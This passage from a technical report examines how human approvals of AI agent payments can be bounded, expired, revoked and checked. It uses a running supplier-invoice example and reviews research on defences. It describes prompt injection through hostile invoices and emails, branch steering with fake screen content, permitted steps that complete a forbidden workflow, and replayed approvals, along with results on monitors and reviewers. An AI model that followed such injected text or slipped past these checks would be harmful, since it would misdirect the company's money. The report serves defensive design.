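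where ∈ means "is one of". The agent may revise its plan for any reason, and the software doesn't need to know the reason, because it checks only whether the revised payment falls inside the set. Here are three revised plans:

| What happened | Payments the agent now wants to make | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V-17 corrected its invoice | 4,650 to V-17, 3,100 to V-22, 2,900 to V-31 | All three go through, for a total of 10,650 |
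| An email asked for an extra payment | The three expected payments, then 900 to V-40 | The software refuses the payment to V-40 |
| Two invoices were higher than expected | 4,800 to V-17, 4,400 to V-22, 3,900 to V-31 | The software refuses the third payment, which would bring the total to 13,100 |

A digest check would have sent the corrected invoice back to the manager. The extra 900 euros would bring the total to 11,700, which is within the limit, so only the list of suppliers stops that payment. In the last plan, each payment is acceptable by itself, but the running total eventually exceeds the limit. Which supplier goes unpaid then depends on the order in which the agent pays them. If the amounts are known before the first payment, the software could check the whole plan and return it to the manager.

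Because of this flexibility, the approval permits 1.5 million different first payments, counted in cents, whereas a digest permits only one. An agent that misread INV-205 as 3,900 euros would overpay V-31 by 1,000 euros without exceeding any limit. Like a digest, the limits prevent a change to V-17's bank account number only if they include that number. If the list includes the account numbers, the company knows that the worst case is 12,000 euros paid to three suppliers it already deals with.

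The manager might instead have written "settle this week's undisputed invoices", which means much the same thing, but a program can't check a payment to V-40 against that sentence until something interprets it. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a system that carries out plans written in natural language, using a language model to decide from the context whether an available tool can perform a step. The calls can therefore vary with the context the model is given, even if the approved sentence stays the same. A plan approved in Claude Code leaves similar room for change.

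Prose can express some conditions that the four limits leave out, such as "undisputed". The company could add that condition only if its records had a dispute field that the software could read.

### Fixing the order of steps

Developers can also restrict a plan by deciding its steps before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. The paper's principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

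In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, which is already in the plan, but it can still change the body, which comes from the calendar.

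A payment plan has more blanks. Suppose the agent commits to reading INV-204 and then paying the stated amount to the supplier named on it. A hostile invoice can't make the agent send an email or open another folder, but it can supply any payee and any amount, so the money can go to the wrong place even though the sequence of tools hasn't changed. Checking those two values against the manager's limits would stop a payment to a stranger, but it would miss an inflated amount below 5,000 euros.

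The protection also depends on how much each tool can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The pattern does not help if the hostile text is in the user's own request, since the agent reads that before it plans.

*Design Patterns* also describes a stricter version in which the model writes a short computer program instead of a list of calls. The program can call tools, and it can send untrusted text to a second model that has no tools. CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. In a related arrangement, the planning model never receives the second model's output. It uses a named placeholder for that output, and ordinary software inserts the value when it makes the call. The planning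 model could arrange a payment of "the amount on INV-204" without reading INV-204. This prevents instructions in the invoice from reaching the planning model, but the amount may still be false.

Restricting what the second model may return also helps. If a separate copy of the model reads each invoice and can answer only "disputed" or "undisputed", flattery in one invoice can distort only the answer for that invoice. This limits the effect of one bad document, but it does not protect the agent's judgment.

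Fixing a plan in advance also lets software check it before the first step runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents, describes a design that verifies the finished plan against fixed security rules. The software can then reject a plan that breaks limits on tools or recipients before any money is spent. It can check limits on amounts only after the plan's blanks are filled in.

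The cost is that the agent can no longer change course when it learns something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this case by case:

- The file assistant struggles when its next command depends on the result of the last one.
- An agent that queries a database can't look at the results and judge whether they answer the question.
- An email and calendar assistant loses little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine what it does next.

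These are the researchers' judgments about designs, and no measurements support them. Even the email assistant needs a plan that leaves some details open, since a request to notify "my regular collaborators" means an unknown number of emails to people it has not yet identified. Likewise, a payment plan might include paying every invoice in a folder. Anyone who can put an invoice in the folder can then add a payment without changing the plan, and only the limit of 12,000 euros restricts how many payments can be added.

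### Plans with branches

Agents that operate a computer screen need more flexibility than this, because it isn't known in advance which windows will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the model writes one plan at the start, with alternative branches for what the screen may show. A second model examines the screen and identifies which case applies. The planning model is never shown the screen, so injected text cannot add a step to the plan.

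The paper identifies a weakness in this design, "branch steering". An attacker changes what the screen shows, for example by disguising a malicious advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent follows a dangerous branch of its own plan. In the accounts department, a plan might include a branch for updating a supplier's details when a payment fails. A convincing fake error message could make the agent follow that branch.

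*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds limits to the branches with a system called COBRA, which sets each branch's permitted destinations, tools and input values during planning. The agent may use a value from an untrusted page only if the value satisfies those limits, and separate software checks each outgoing request against them. To reduce the risk that the plan omits something, COBRA generates five plans from the same trusted input and merges them. The added branches should make the agent more useful, but they also give an attacker more paths that it can try to steer the agent into.

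COBRA's limits play the same role as the manager's, but a language model writes them from approved descriptions of the website, and no person has to agree to them. A person could review the limits before the plan starts, but a merged plan with many branches is much harder to read than four lines about three suppliers.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts limits like the manager's into signed records called mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves a closed mandate, which covers one finished purchase, while a user who will be away approves an open mandate, which contains limits. When the agent later finds a suitable purchase, it fills in a closed mandate and signs it with its own key. The parties that release the money receive both mandates and must use ordinary code, not a language model, to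 check that the purchase falls within the limits. An open mandate is therefore a bounded approval in the sense used here. Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, call the user's advance approval an Intent Mandate and the approval of a finished purchase a Cart Mandate.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a closed mandate fixes the payee, the amount and currency, and the means of payment, such as a particular card. It also includes a digest of the order that the merchant signed, so an agent can't use it to pay for a different order. An open mandate may fix any of these and set limits on the rest. The manager's limits would translate roughly as follows:

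| The manager's limit | Nearest limit in AP2 | What the checking software must know |
|---|---|---|
| Only V-17, V-22 or V-31 | Allowed payees | The payee of this payment |
| At most 5,000 euros to each supplier | Amount range | The amount of this payment |
| At most 12,000 euros in total | Budget | The amount of this payment and the sum of all earlier ones |
| Today only | Execution date | The date of this payment |

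The second row is an imperfect match because an amount range would stop a payment of 5,200 euros to V-17 but allow two of 2,600. The company could give each supplier its own mandate with a budget of 5,000 euros, but none of the three mandates would contain the overall limit of 12,000. However, AP2 lets developers define their own limits, so they could add a total for each supplier.

Spending limits also need clear units. *Payment Mandate* defines the amount range in whole cents, yet its example sets a maximum of 100.50. Its example budget is 1000.00 with no unit, although payments are in cents. Software that compared a payment in cents with a budget in euros would reject almost every payment. Comparing a payment in euros with a budget in cents would raise the limit a hundredfold.

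AP2 is designed for shopping, so paying a supplier's invoice is not quite what it was built for. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that the first version supports payment methods such as cards, with bank transfers planned for later. A companion record, the checkout mandate, limits which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. The agent cannot use one open checkout mandate for several orders, because the designers have not yet decided how to prevent duplicates. If a merchant or payment provider can't determine whether a limit applies, it can return an error that sends the final purchase back to the user for approval.

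### Who keeps the running total

The software can check a payee or a date from one payment alone, but to check a budget it must also keep track of all earlier payments. Under AP2's rule, the software adds the requested amount to the sum of earlier payments, compares the result with the maximum, and records the new sum after approval.

When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference code, it rejected every attempt to use a mandate for another payee or currency, but it enforced the budget less strictly. The code relies on the calling program to supply the record of past spending. Unless a developer stores that record and adds it up, two payments that are each below the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it. In that case, the plan that came to 13,100 euros would go through in full, because the software would compare each payment with 12,000 without counting earlier ones.

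Keeping a running total is not quite enough to enforce a spending limit if payment requests can arrive together. Suppose the total is 6,000 euros when requests for 4,000 and 3,000 arrive. If the software reads the total for both requests before adding either, both can pass and the agent spends 13,000 euros, which exceeds the limit. The software has to check the limit and update the total in one atomic operation.

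A spending total is safer when it is kept by whoever releases the money, because the agent then plays no part in the count. AP2 forbids an agent to use an open mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, unless the mandate includes a separate limit that permits repeated use. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes the threat behind this rule, in which injected text leads an agent to approve several purchases with the same mandate. But the rule relies on the compliance of the same agent that the injected text has taken over. Payment providers and networks may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

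Replacing an approval can reset the count of what the agent has spent. According to *Amend a mandate*, the documentation for Dakota's payments service, which has its own mandates, customers who wanted to change a limit once had to cancel the mandate and create another. Dakota recorded spending per mandate, so the agent silently received a fresh budget. If the manager replaced the approval just to correct a supplier's name after the agent had spent 9,000 euros, the agent could spend another 12,000. Dakota's fix, still in early access, adds a new version to the existing mandate and carries the spending over.

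The total should also include money that the agent has promised but not yet paid. Otherwise the agent might schedule more than it can spend, and the service would refuse a payment only when it came due, days later. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* therefore counts scheduled payments against the budget. Dakota also keeps separate totals for each payee and for all payees together, which the manager's second and third limits require.

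### One careless approval, many payments

Kodathala and colleagues included bounded approvals, which they call grants, in their own gateway. A person who approves a call can tick a box to allow similar ones. The gateway, not the agent, then writes the grant from the approved call. It keeps every parameter fixed except the amount, which gets a cap, and free text, which gets a maximum length. Recipients and accounts can never vary. Each grant also limits the number of uses and the total amount, has an expiry time, and works for only one tool in one session.

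This is narrower than the manager's approval, which covers three suppliers. The manager would need three grants, and something would still have to enforce the limit on their combined total. The gateway partly addresses this with a separate rule that counts all of a user's actions except reading. By default, after five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, the rule requires a new approval that no grant can replace. This makes it harder to split a large payment into small ones that each stay below a threshold.

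The researchers simulated an agent that tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. Without grants, the attempt reached the approver as an ordinary request, and an approver programmed to overlook some details let it through 20 per cent of the time. With grants, the software detected the changed recipient and the rate fell to zero. But for an approver programmed to be careless, grants raised the attempt's success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless click on a grant also approved its later uses. The exact rates depend on assumptions about how often an approver misses things, but their direction is plausible, because a bounded approval leaves the approver with fewer decisions and makes each one more important to get right.

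### Permitted steps that lead to a forbidden result

The agent can also stay within every limit on recipients and amounts and still do something the user ruled out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example similar to the accounts department. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Text injected through a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and a digest of the call would match, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction because its contents came from the raw invoice rows.

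A running total is a simple kind of memory, since it condenses all the earlier payments into one number. This case needs a fuller one. The researchers' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records the calls that the agent actually makes and ignores its own account of them. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the ledger gives the file the combined ancestry of all its inputs:

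L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L is the set of sources that something descends from, ∪ combines sets, and ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. The rule is conservative because it counts an input even if the agent copied nothing from it. Genuine summary totals also descend from the raw rows, so the monitor must also consider how the agent derived the file.

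Before a consequential step, the monitor compares the projected result with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the history is incomplete, "unknown". The ledger can pass its findings to a person or to a gate that automatically blocks steps marked "violation" or "unknown".

The screen shows the reviewer the original restriction, the exact call, and a sentence stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer then decides whether that breaks the restriction. The researchers tested the screen with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

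| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the ledger's screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, so one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps. Real managers will also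 see far fewer malicious requests than these volunteers did, and may stop looking for them.

The automatic gate had a clearer effect. In tests with two small language models as agents, it reduced the number of malicious runs in which forbidden actions went through from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with the gate. In a separate test, the monitor identified 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its memory of those steps, it identified 16.

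These results assume that the monitor has a complete record of the agent's actions and that the user stated the restriction. When part of the record was missing, the monitor found only 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every "unknown" cut the share of legitimate runs completed to 76.7 per cent. An accounts agent that works across a mailbox, a file store and a bank's website may well leave such gaps, because each service keeps its own log.

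## Expiry, single use and withdrawal of approvals

An approval with no time limit would allow the payment for INV-203 to go out at 10:40 today or at any time next month. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangGraph kept a reviewer's answer with no expiry time and no way to withdraw it. The manager's approval for the week's invoices was stricter because it expired at the end of the day, but midnight is an arbitrary deadline. To choose a better one, the company must first decide which delay it wants to limit.

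### Three time limits

| What the limit covers | Clock starts | Clock stops | V-17 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a request may wait | The manager sees the request, 09:51 | The manager answers, 10:00 | 9 minutes |
| How long an approval lasts | The manager answers, 10:00 | The payment commits, 10:40 | 40 minutes |
| How old the snapshot may be | The agent reads the records, 09:50 | The payment commits, 10:40 | 50 minutes |

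An approval request needs a time limit and a rule for what happens if no one answers. AWS lists approval steps without a timeout as a common mistake, since the agent can stall indefinitely. When the time runs out, it recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates "hold", where a required condition is still open, from "escalate", where someone else has to decide, and neither outcome permits the action.

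Suppose the request passes to the finance director at 11:00. By then the supplier data in it is seventy minutes old, and giving the director a new deadline does not update that data. Before the director sees the request, the agent should read the supplier record again and prepare a new one.

If a company sets time limits on both the request and the approval, the snapshot's age at execution is limited to roughly their sum. With an hour to answer the request and fifteen minutes to use the approval, the 09:50 records could be about 76 minutes old when the payment goes out. Anything the agent read earlier in the task needs its own limit.

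### A fifteen-minute approval

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents that run unattended, gives a short example of an approval that expires. The approval is a record with the digest of the exact action, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry time fifteen minutes later, and a nonce, which is a random identifier that works only once. Before it acts, the program requires that:

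1. the expiry time has not passed
2. the digest of the current action matches the approved one
3. nobody has used the nonce before, and it marks the nonce as used

If the manager approves the V-17 payment at 10:00, the approval expires at 10:15. The program will not make the payment at 10:40, even if nothing has changed.

The program also rechecks the facts the person relied on, such as whether a quiz is still unpublished and has no attempts. If any of them has changed, it stops and returns the reason, the current state and a new proposal. The slides' instruction to students is to "never silently stretch the old approval". The manager would therefore get a new request to judge, with current records, and the old approval would not count.

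The fifteen minutes start when the person approves, so they don't include the time before that. At 10:15 the V-17 records are already 25 minutes old, and they could have been hours old if the manager had answered late.

Starting the clock at the snapshot fixes this, but the limit would then end at 10:05, five minutes after the manager's answer. A manager who came back from a meeting at 10:10 would find the request had lapsed. The software could instead reread the records when the manager opens the request and restart the clock then.

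### What a shorter limit costs

Suppose the limit runs from the snapshot and the relevant facts change once every eight hours on average. Under the probability model used earlier for the window, if a payment runs just as a 15-minute limit ends, there is a 3.1 per cent chance that a relevant fact has changed since the snapshot. With a 60-minute limit, the chance is 11.8 per cent.

The cost depends on how long payments take. Suppose the delay between the snapshot and the moment a payment is ready to run follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. The chance that the delay exceeds a limit of L minutes is then

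exp(−L / 20)

which gives 47 per cent for a 15-minute limit and 5 per cent for a 60-minute limit. These are the approvals that expire unused, counting requests that lapse before the manager answers.

Most of the payments that do run will run well before the limit, so their average risk is lower than the risk at the limit. Let λ be the rate of change, 1/480 per minute, and μ the rate at which payments become ready, 1/20 per minute. Averaging over all the payments that run in time gives a chance of change of

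1 − [μ / (λ + μ)] × [1 − exp(−(λ + μ)L)] / [1 − exp(−μL)]

| Limit | Chance of change at the limit | Average over payments that run | Approvals that expire unused | Requests per 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.1% | 1.4% | 47% | About 1,900 |
| 60 minutes | 11.8% | 3.4% | 5% | About 1,050 |
| None | No limit | 4.0% | 0% | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that every expired request starts again with a new snapshot and a similar delay. For every 1,000 payments, cutting the limit from 60 minutes to 15 avoids about 20 that would have been based on facts that had changed, but it sends the manager about 840 extra requests, or about 41 for each payment avoided. The extra work may be reasonable for large transfers, but many changes are harmless, so avoiding one payment that would have gone wrong takes even more requests.

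This result depends most on how the delays are distributed. If every payment took exactly 20 minutes, a 15-minute limit would stop them all and a 60-minute limit would stop none. Real delays may also vary much more, like the pauses in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, which were mostly short but occasionally lasted many hours. A 15-minute limit would then return somewhat more than one request in ten, including those most likely to be out of date.

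The rate of change is the other important assumption. For a supplier that changes its bank once a year, the risk at 15 minutes is about one in 35,000, so a shorter limit would barely reduce the risk from innocent changes. The model also treats delays and changes as unrelated, although an accounts department may have long queues and many corrections at the same time at the end of the month.

The company can often do better by asking for approval later. In the V-17 example, 38 of the 50 minutes passed in a queue after the manager had answered. If the run waited in the queue first, and the agent read the record and asked for approval only when the payment could go out, the window would shrink to about twelve minutes without giving the manager more requests to answer.

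### Withdrawal before the approval expires

Suppose the manager withdraws the approval at 10:20, before it expires. If the payment software stores approvals in its own database, it can check the approval and make the payment in one atomic step, so the withdrawal takes effect immediately. But often one service stores approvals and another makes payments. The payment service could query the approval service first, but the manager might withdraw the approval after the reply but before the payment.

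Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which is a temporary permission for one exact payment. The approval service issues it shortly before the payment, after checking that the manager's approval still stands. The reservation contains the version of the record it applies to, an expiry time and a nonce. The payment service then checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the payment, without contacting the approval service again.

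Let τ (tau) be how long a reservation lasts, and let each service's clock be within ε (epsilon) of a common time. Santos-Grueiro proves that the payment service can use the reservation no later than

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued it. The 2ε covers the worst combination of clocks. If the approval service's clock runs fast by ε, it writes an expiry time that is too late by ε. If the payment service's clock runs slow by ε, it accepts the reservation for another ε after that. For a 30-second reservation and clocks within one second, the limit is 32 seconds.

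A reservation remains valid after the manager withdraws approval. If the approval service issues a one-hour reservation at 10:00, a withdrawal at 10:20 won't stop a payment at 10:40. If the service instead issues a 30-second reservation only when the payment is about to run, the withdrawal at 10:20 prevents it from being issued. Only a withdrawal in the last half-minute or so before the payment comes too late.

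Santos-Grueiro says that closing even that gap requires either reservations that the approval service can revoke or a commit that both services coordinate. With revocable reservations, notice of the withdrawal has to reach the payment service before it pays, while a coordinated commit lets the payment through only if both services confirm it at that moment. Both arrangements make payments depend on the connection between the services. If the approval service is down, the payment service must either stop paying or risk making a payment whose approval has been withdrawn.

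*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* assigns a version number to the facts on which permission rests. Withdrawing an approval can advance that number, and the software that guards the action must then reject any permission tied to the old version. The withdrawal can take effect immediately only if that software receives the new number before it acts.

Very short reservations are practical if the software uses them quickly enough. Santos-Grueiro had sixteen workers send requests at once, each for a different record. When all sixteen shared one client process, almost no request finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, because the median delay between receiving and using a reservation was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95 per cent of requests then finished in time. When all sixteen tried to change the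 same record, only one succeeded however long the reservation lasted, because the first write changed the record's version.

There is less evidence on withdrawal. In the tests with separate services, every withdrawal came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals during a reservation's life only with simulated clock steps.

### One approval, one payment

An unexpired approval may still release the same payment twice. Kodathala and colleagues checked for this in their audit by repeating the same call, trying the approval on another call, and restoring an earlier state of the run. In OpenAI's toolkit, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI, the approved action ran a second time after the state was restored and the run resumed. These approvals had no identifier or expiry time of their own, so the only record of their use was in the state that the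 rollback erased. The approval steps in CrewAI and AutoGen passed because they request approval again for every call.

OpenAI's toolkit had passed the audit's test of binding, which shows that binding and single use are separate protections. A digest confirms that the second payment is identical to the first, but it doesn't stop the company from paying twice when it owes the money only once.

A rollback can happen without an attacker. Suppose the server fails at 10:41 and the company restores the run as it stood at 10:30, after the approval but before the payment. When the run resumes, it may pay the supplier another 4,800 euros. To prevent this, the company has to store the record that the approval was used outside the run, where restoring the run doesn't change it.

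A nonce does not prevent repeated execution if the agent can obtain a new one for the same approval. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. An agent that replans, retries or recovers from a crash requests the payment again, and the approval service issues a new nonce for the manager's original approval, so the agent pays twice while using each nonce only once. The remedy is a lasting record of the action, the confirmation and the number of executions left, which the issuer never resets. In the researchers' tests, nonces alone did not prevent the repetition, but two designs with a lasting record did.

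Refusing a second release does not always prevent a second payment. Suppose the payment service sends the money at 10:40 but its reply gets lost. The agent's software can't tell whether the payment went through. Retrying under a new reference may pay the supplier twice, but giving up would leave the supplier unpaid if the first attempt had failed. Xu and colleagues therefore combine the record with a service that is idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. The software can then retry with the same identifier, and the payment service returns the result of the first attempt.

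If the software marks the approval as used and fails before paying, the manager has to approve again. If it pays first and fails before marking the approval as used, it may pay twice. Santos-Grueiro's payment service avoids both problems by recording the use and making the change in one database transaction.

Expiry helps keep these records small. A payment service can delete a nonce once the approval expires, since it would refuse that approval anyway. The approval service has to keep its record longer, until it can no longer issue another identifier for the same answer.

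### Standing approvals over time

A standing approval is meant to be used repeatedly, so limiting it to one use makes no sense. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for the way such once-valid permissions become stale, excessive or ambiguous when the task ends, the user changes the instructions, the data becomes more sensitive or something corrupts the agent's context. An expiry time solves only part of this problem, because it may come long after the task ends or while the agent still needs the permission to finish it.

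The approval for the week's invoices has the first problem. Suppose the agent has paid the three suppliers a total of 10,650 euros by 11:00. The approval still permits another 1,350 euros in payments until midnight, although no approved work remains. If the agent reads a hostile message that afternoon, it could be manipulated into paying up to that amount to one of the three suppliers.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes ending a permission when the work that justified it ends. In one example, a coding agent has to change a second file to finish a task. The software grants access to that file and withdraws it once the relevant tests pass. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it needs a new grant to open the file again, and it can't get one just by saying it needs access.

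In small controlled tests, this software refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after the work had ended. A version that gave the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. The refusals follow from the design, so the more useful finding is that early withdrawal did not hurt the work, as both versions completed the tasks equally well. The approach works only if trusted software can observe an event that marks the end of the work, such as tests passing or three invoices being paid. A task like "settle any undisputed invoice" has no clear end.

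The agent itself may also change during a standing approval. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether an old authorisation remains valid after a change to the agent's model, memory or stage of work. It compares the problem to a time-of-check to time-of-use failure in which the authorisation setting changes while the protected resource stays the same. A company could end every standing approval when it installs a new model, but the manager might then have many to renew on the same day.

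AWS recommends that the company make standing approvals revocable, and that it either require riskier ones to be reconfirmed at set intervals or not offer them at all. A standing approval can also work through single-use approvals. Under Santos-Grueiro's rules, an "always allow" choice is valid if the approval service uses the recorded scope to derive a separate permission for each exact action. The manager isn't asked each time, but the service stops issuing permissions once the standing approval is withdrawn.

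### Renewal and careless approval

The strongest objection to short limits is that people stop reading approval requests when they have to renew them constantly. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants. A 15-minute limit could therefore lead people to grant permanent approval.

Reports from users suggest that this happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, users complained that prompts showed a command without its effect on the files. Such reports can't show how common the behaviour is, but they explain why people choose it.

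A controlled study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions. It analysed data from 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action separately. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. A third group relied on a model to review the actions.

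The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. However, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who approved each action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group. The group did not reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

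Yan's result suggests that a company can't expect careful decisions just because it asks for approval less often. It doesn't show that fewer prompts made people less careful, because Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways. A single session with 18 prompts also doesn't reproduce months of renewals.

Hospitals have more experience with repeated prompts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study of two academic medical centres where the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013. Many overrides may have been correct, because the review also finds that the alerts are not specific enough. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that UK nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift felt less vigilant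 and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. That comparison relied partly on self-reports and can't establish that the number of alerts caused the difference.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue: too much work, including the effort of picking out the useful alerts, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert many times. A renewal is close to the second case, because the manager sees the same supplier and amount again. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said that relevance and timing also mattered. One participant said that an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart got in the way of what they had opened it to do.

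The comparison with hospitals supports asking for a renewal when the manager is already dealing with payments, and showing first what has changed since the last request. It is imperfect, because medical alerts warn clinicians about their own decisions, while an approval request concerns an agent's. The company should also cap the number of open requests. In the seven rows where Kodathala and colleagues could measure this, no runtime limited the number of open requests, and in five runtimes a single model turn produced 20.

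### Changes inside the limit

Suppose the colleague edits the bank account in record V-17 at 10:05 and the payment runs at 10:12. The fifteen-minute approval is still valid, the manager hasn't withdrawn it, and nobody has used its nonce. If the approved form names only V-17, the digest also matches, and the money goes to the new account.

A shorter time limit makes an innocent change less likely, but it doesn't stop a change made within the limit, whether by chance or by design. Even with an approval that expires after two minutes, the money would go to the new account if the edit came one minute after the manager's answer and the payment ran thirty seconds later. The recheck of the facts in UT Austin's example is meant for such cases. For V-17, it would have to compare the bank account itself with the one in the 09:50 record.

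## Fetching parameters at execution time

At 09:50 the record for supplier V-17 shows a bank account ending in 4471. At 10:15 a colleague replaces it with one ending in 4477, and at 10:40 the payment software has to use one of the two accounts.

Fetching at execution time means looking the number up again just before the action takes effect. The approved action contains a reference, such as V-17, and trusted code uses it to read the current value from the authoritative system. Trusted code is ordinary software that the agent can't alter. The authoritative system is the one whose records the company treats as correct, here its supplier database.

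This keeps account numbers in the agent's context out of the payment. If the agent had copied the number into its call at 09:50, the number would have been fifty minutes old when the payment was made. If a hostile email at 10:20 had supplied an account ending in 9902, the agent might have repeated that number in its reasoning, but a call that accepts only a supplier reference has no field for it. The agent could still name the wrong supplier, so the reference has to match what the manager approved.

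### Old values and unseen values

Fetching parameters at execution time conflicts with exact approval. A stored call that includes the account ending in 4471 may pay an account the supplier has closed. If the colleague edited the record because the old number belonged to a fraudster, the stored call pays the fraudster 25 minutes after the correction.

Now suppose the form lists only V-17 and the software fetches the account number at 10:40. An honest correction then works as intended. But if the colleague is dishonest, or believed a forged letter about new bank details, the software pays 4,800 euros into an account the manager never saw.

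Software can't tell an honest edit from a dishonest one, but it can notice that the number has changed:

1. At 09:50 trusted code reads the account number and puts it in the form that the manager sees.
2. At 10:40 it reads the record again and compares the two numbers.
3. If they are equal, it pays. If not, it holds the payment and shows the manager both numbers.

For values that normally move, the company can allow a tolerance. Let v₀ be the value the manager approved, v₁ the value fetched at execution and t the tolerance. The software proceeds only if

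|v₁ − v₀| ≤ t

The tolerance t is zero for an account number, because two accounts that differ by one digit may belong to different people. It can be larger for an exchange rate. Suppose invoice INV-204 is for 3,400 dollars, and a dollar costs 0.91 euros when the manager approves the payment, so the total is 3,094 euros. With a tolerance of one per cent, the software would pay at a rate of 0.915 (3,111 euros) but ask for approval again at 0.93 (3,162 euros).

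The software must always compare the newly fetched rate with the approved value, v₀. If it replaced v₀ with each new rate, ten rises of one per cent would each pass, and the price would end up 10.5 per cent higher without the manager being asked again.

The comparison and the payment should also happen in one atomic operation. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that read a record, checked it and then wrote unconditionally. When they placed a change between the check and the write, 45.5 per cent of the trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When changes came at random times, the share was at most 0.2 per cent.

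### Which values to freeze and which to fetch

| Treatment | Typical parameters | What happens at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Payee's account, invoice, file or record to be changed | The software compares the current value with the approved one and asks again after any difference |
| Fetch under a limit | Price, exchange rate, bank fee | The software uses the current value if it is within the limit |
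| Fetch without showing the model | Passwords, access keys | The payment software obtains the key itself and the agent never receives it |

Freezing a value makes sense if changing it would make the payment a different action. A limit suits values that the manager expects to change, when only the size of the change matters.

The manager doesn't evaluate credentials. A stored access key may expire while the payment waits, and injected text could trick an agent that has seen the key into revealing it. Having the payment software fetch the key at execution time avoids both problems. But a key can also determine which account the money leaves. If the software fetched the key for the company's dollar account, the supplier would receive the right amount, but the money would come from the wrong account. The company should fix the choice of paying account at approval and let the software fetch only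 the key for that account.

The same parameter can be fixed under one approval and fetched at execution under another. When the manager approves one payment of 4,800 euros, the amount is fixed, and a corrected invoice for 4,650 euros goes back to the manager. Under the plan for the week's invoices, the agent may fetch the amount from each invoice, within the limit of 5,000 euros per supplier. Under *AID-Guard*, the designer must choose between the two for every parameter that affects security, since each value must match either a constant in the approval or a source that the software can verify.

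### Version checks

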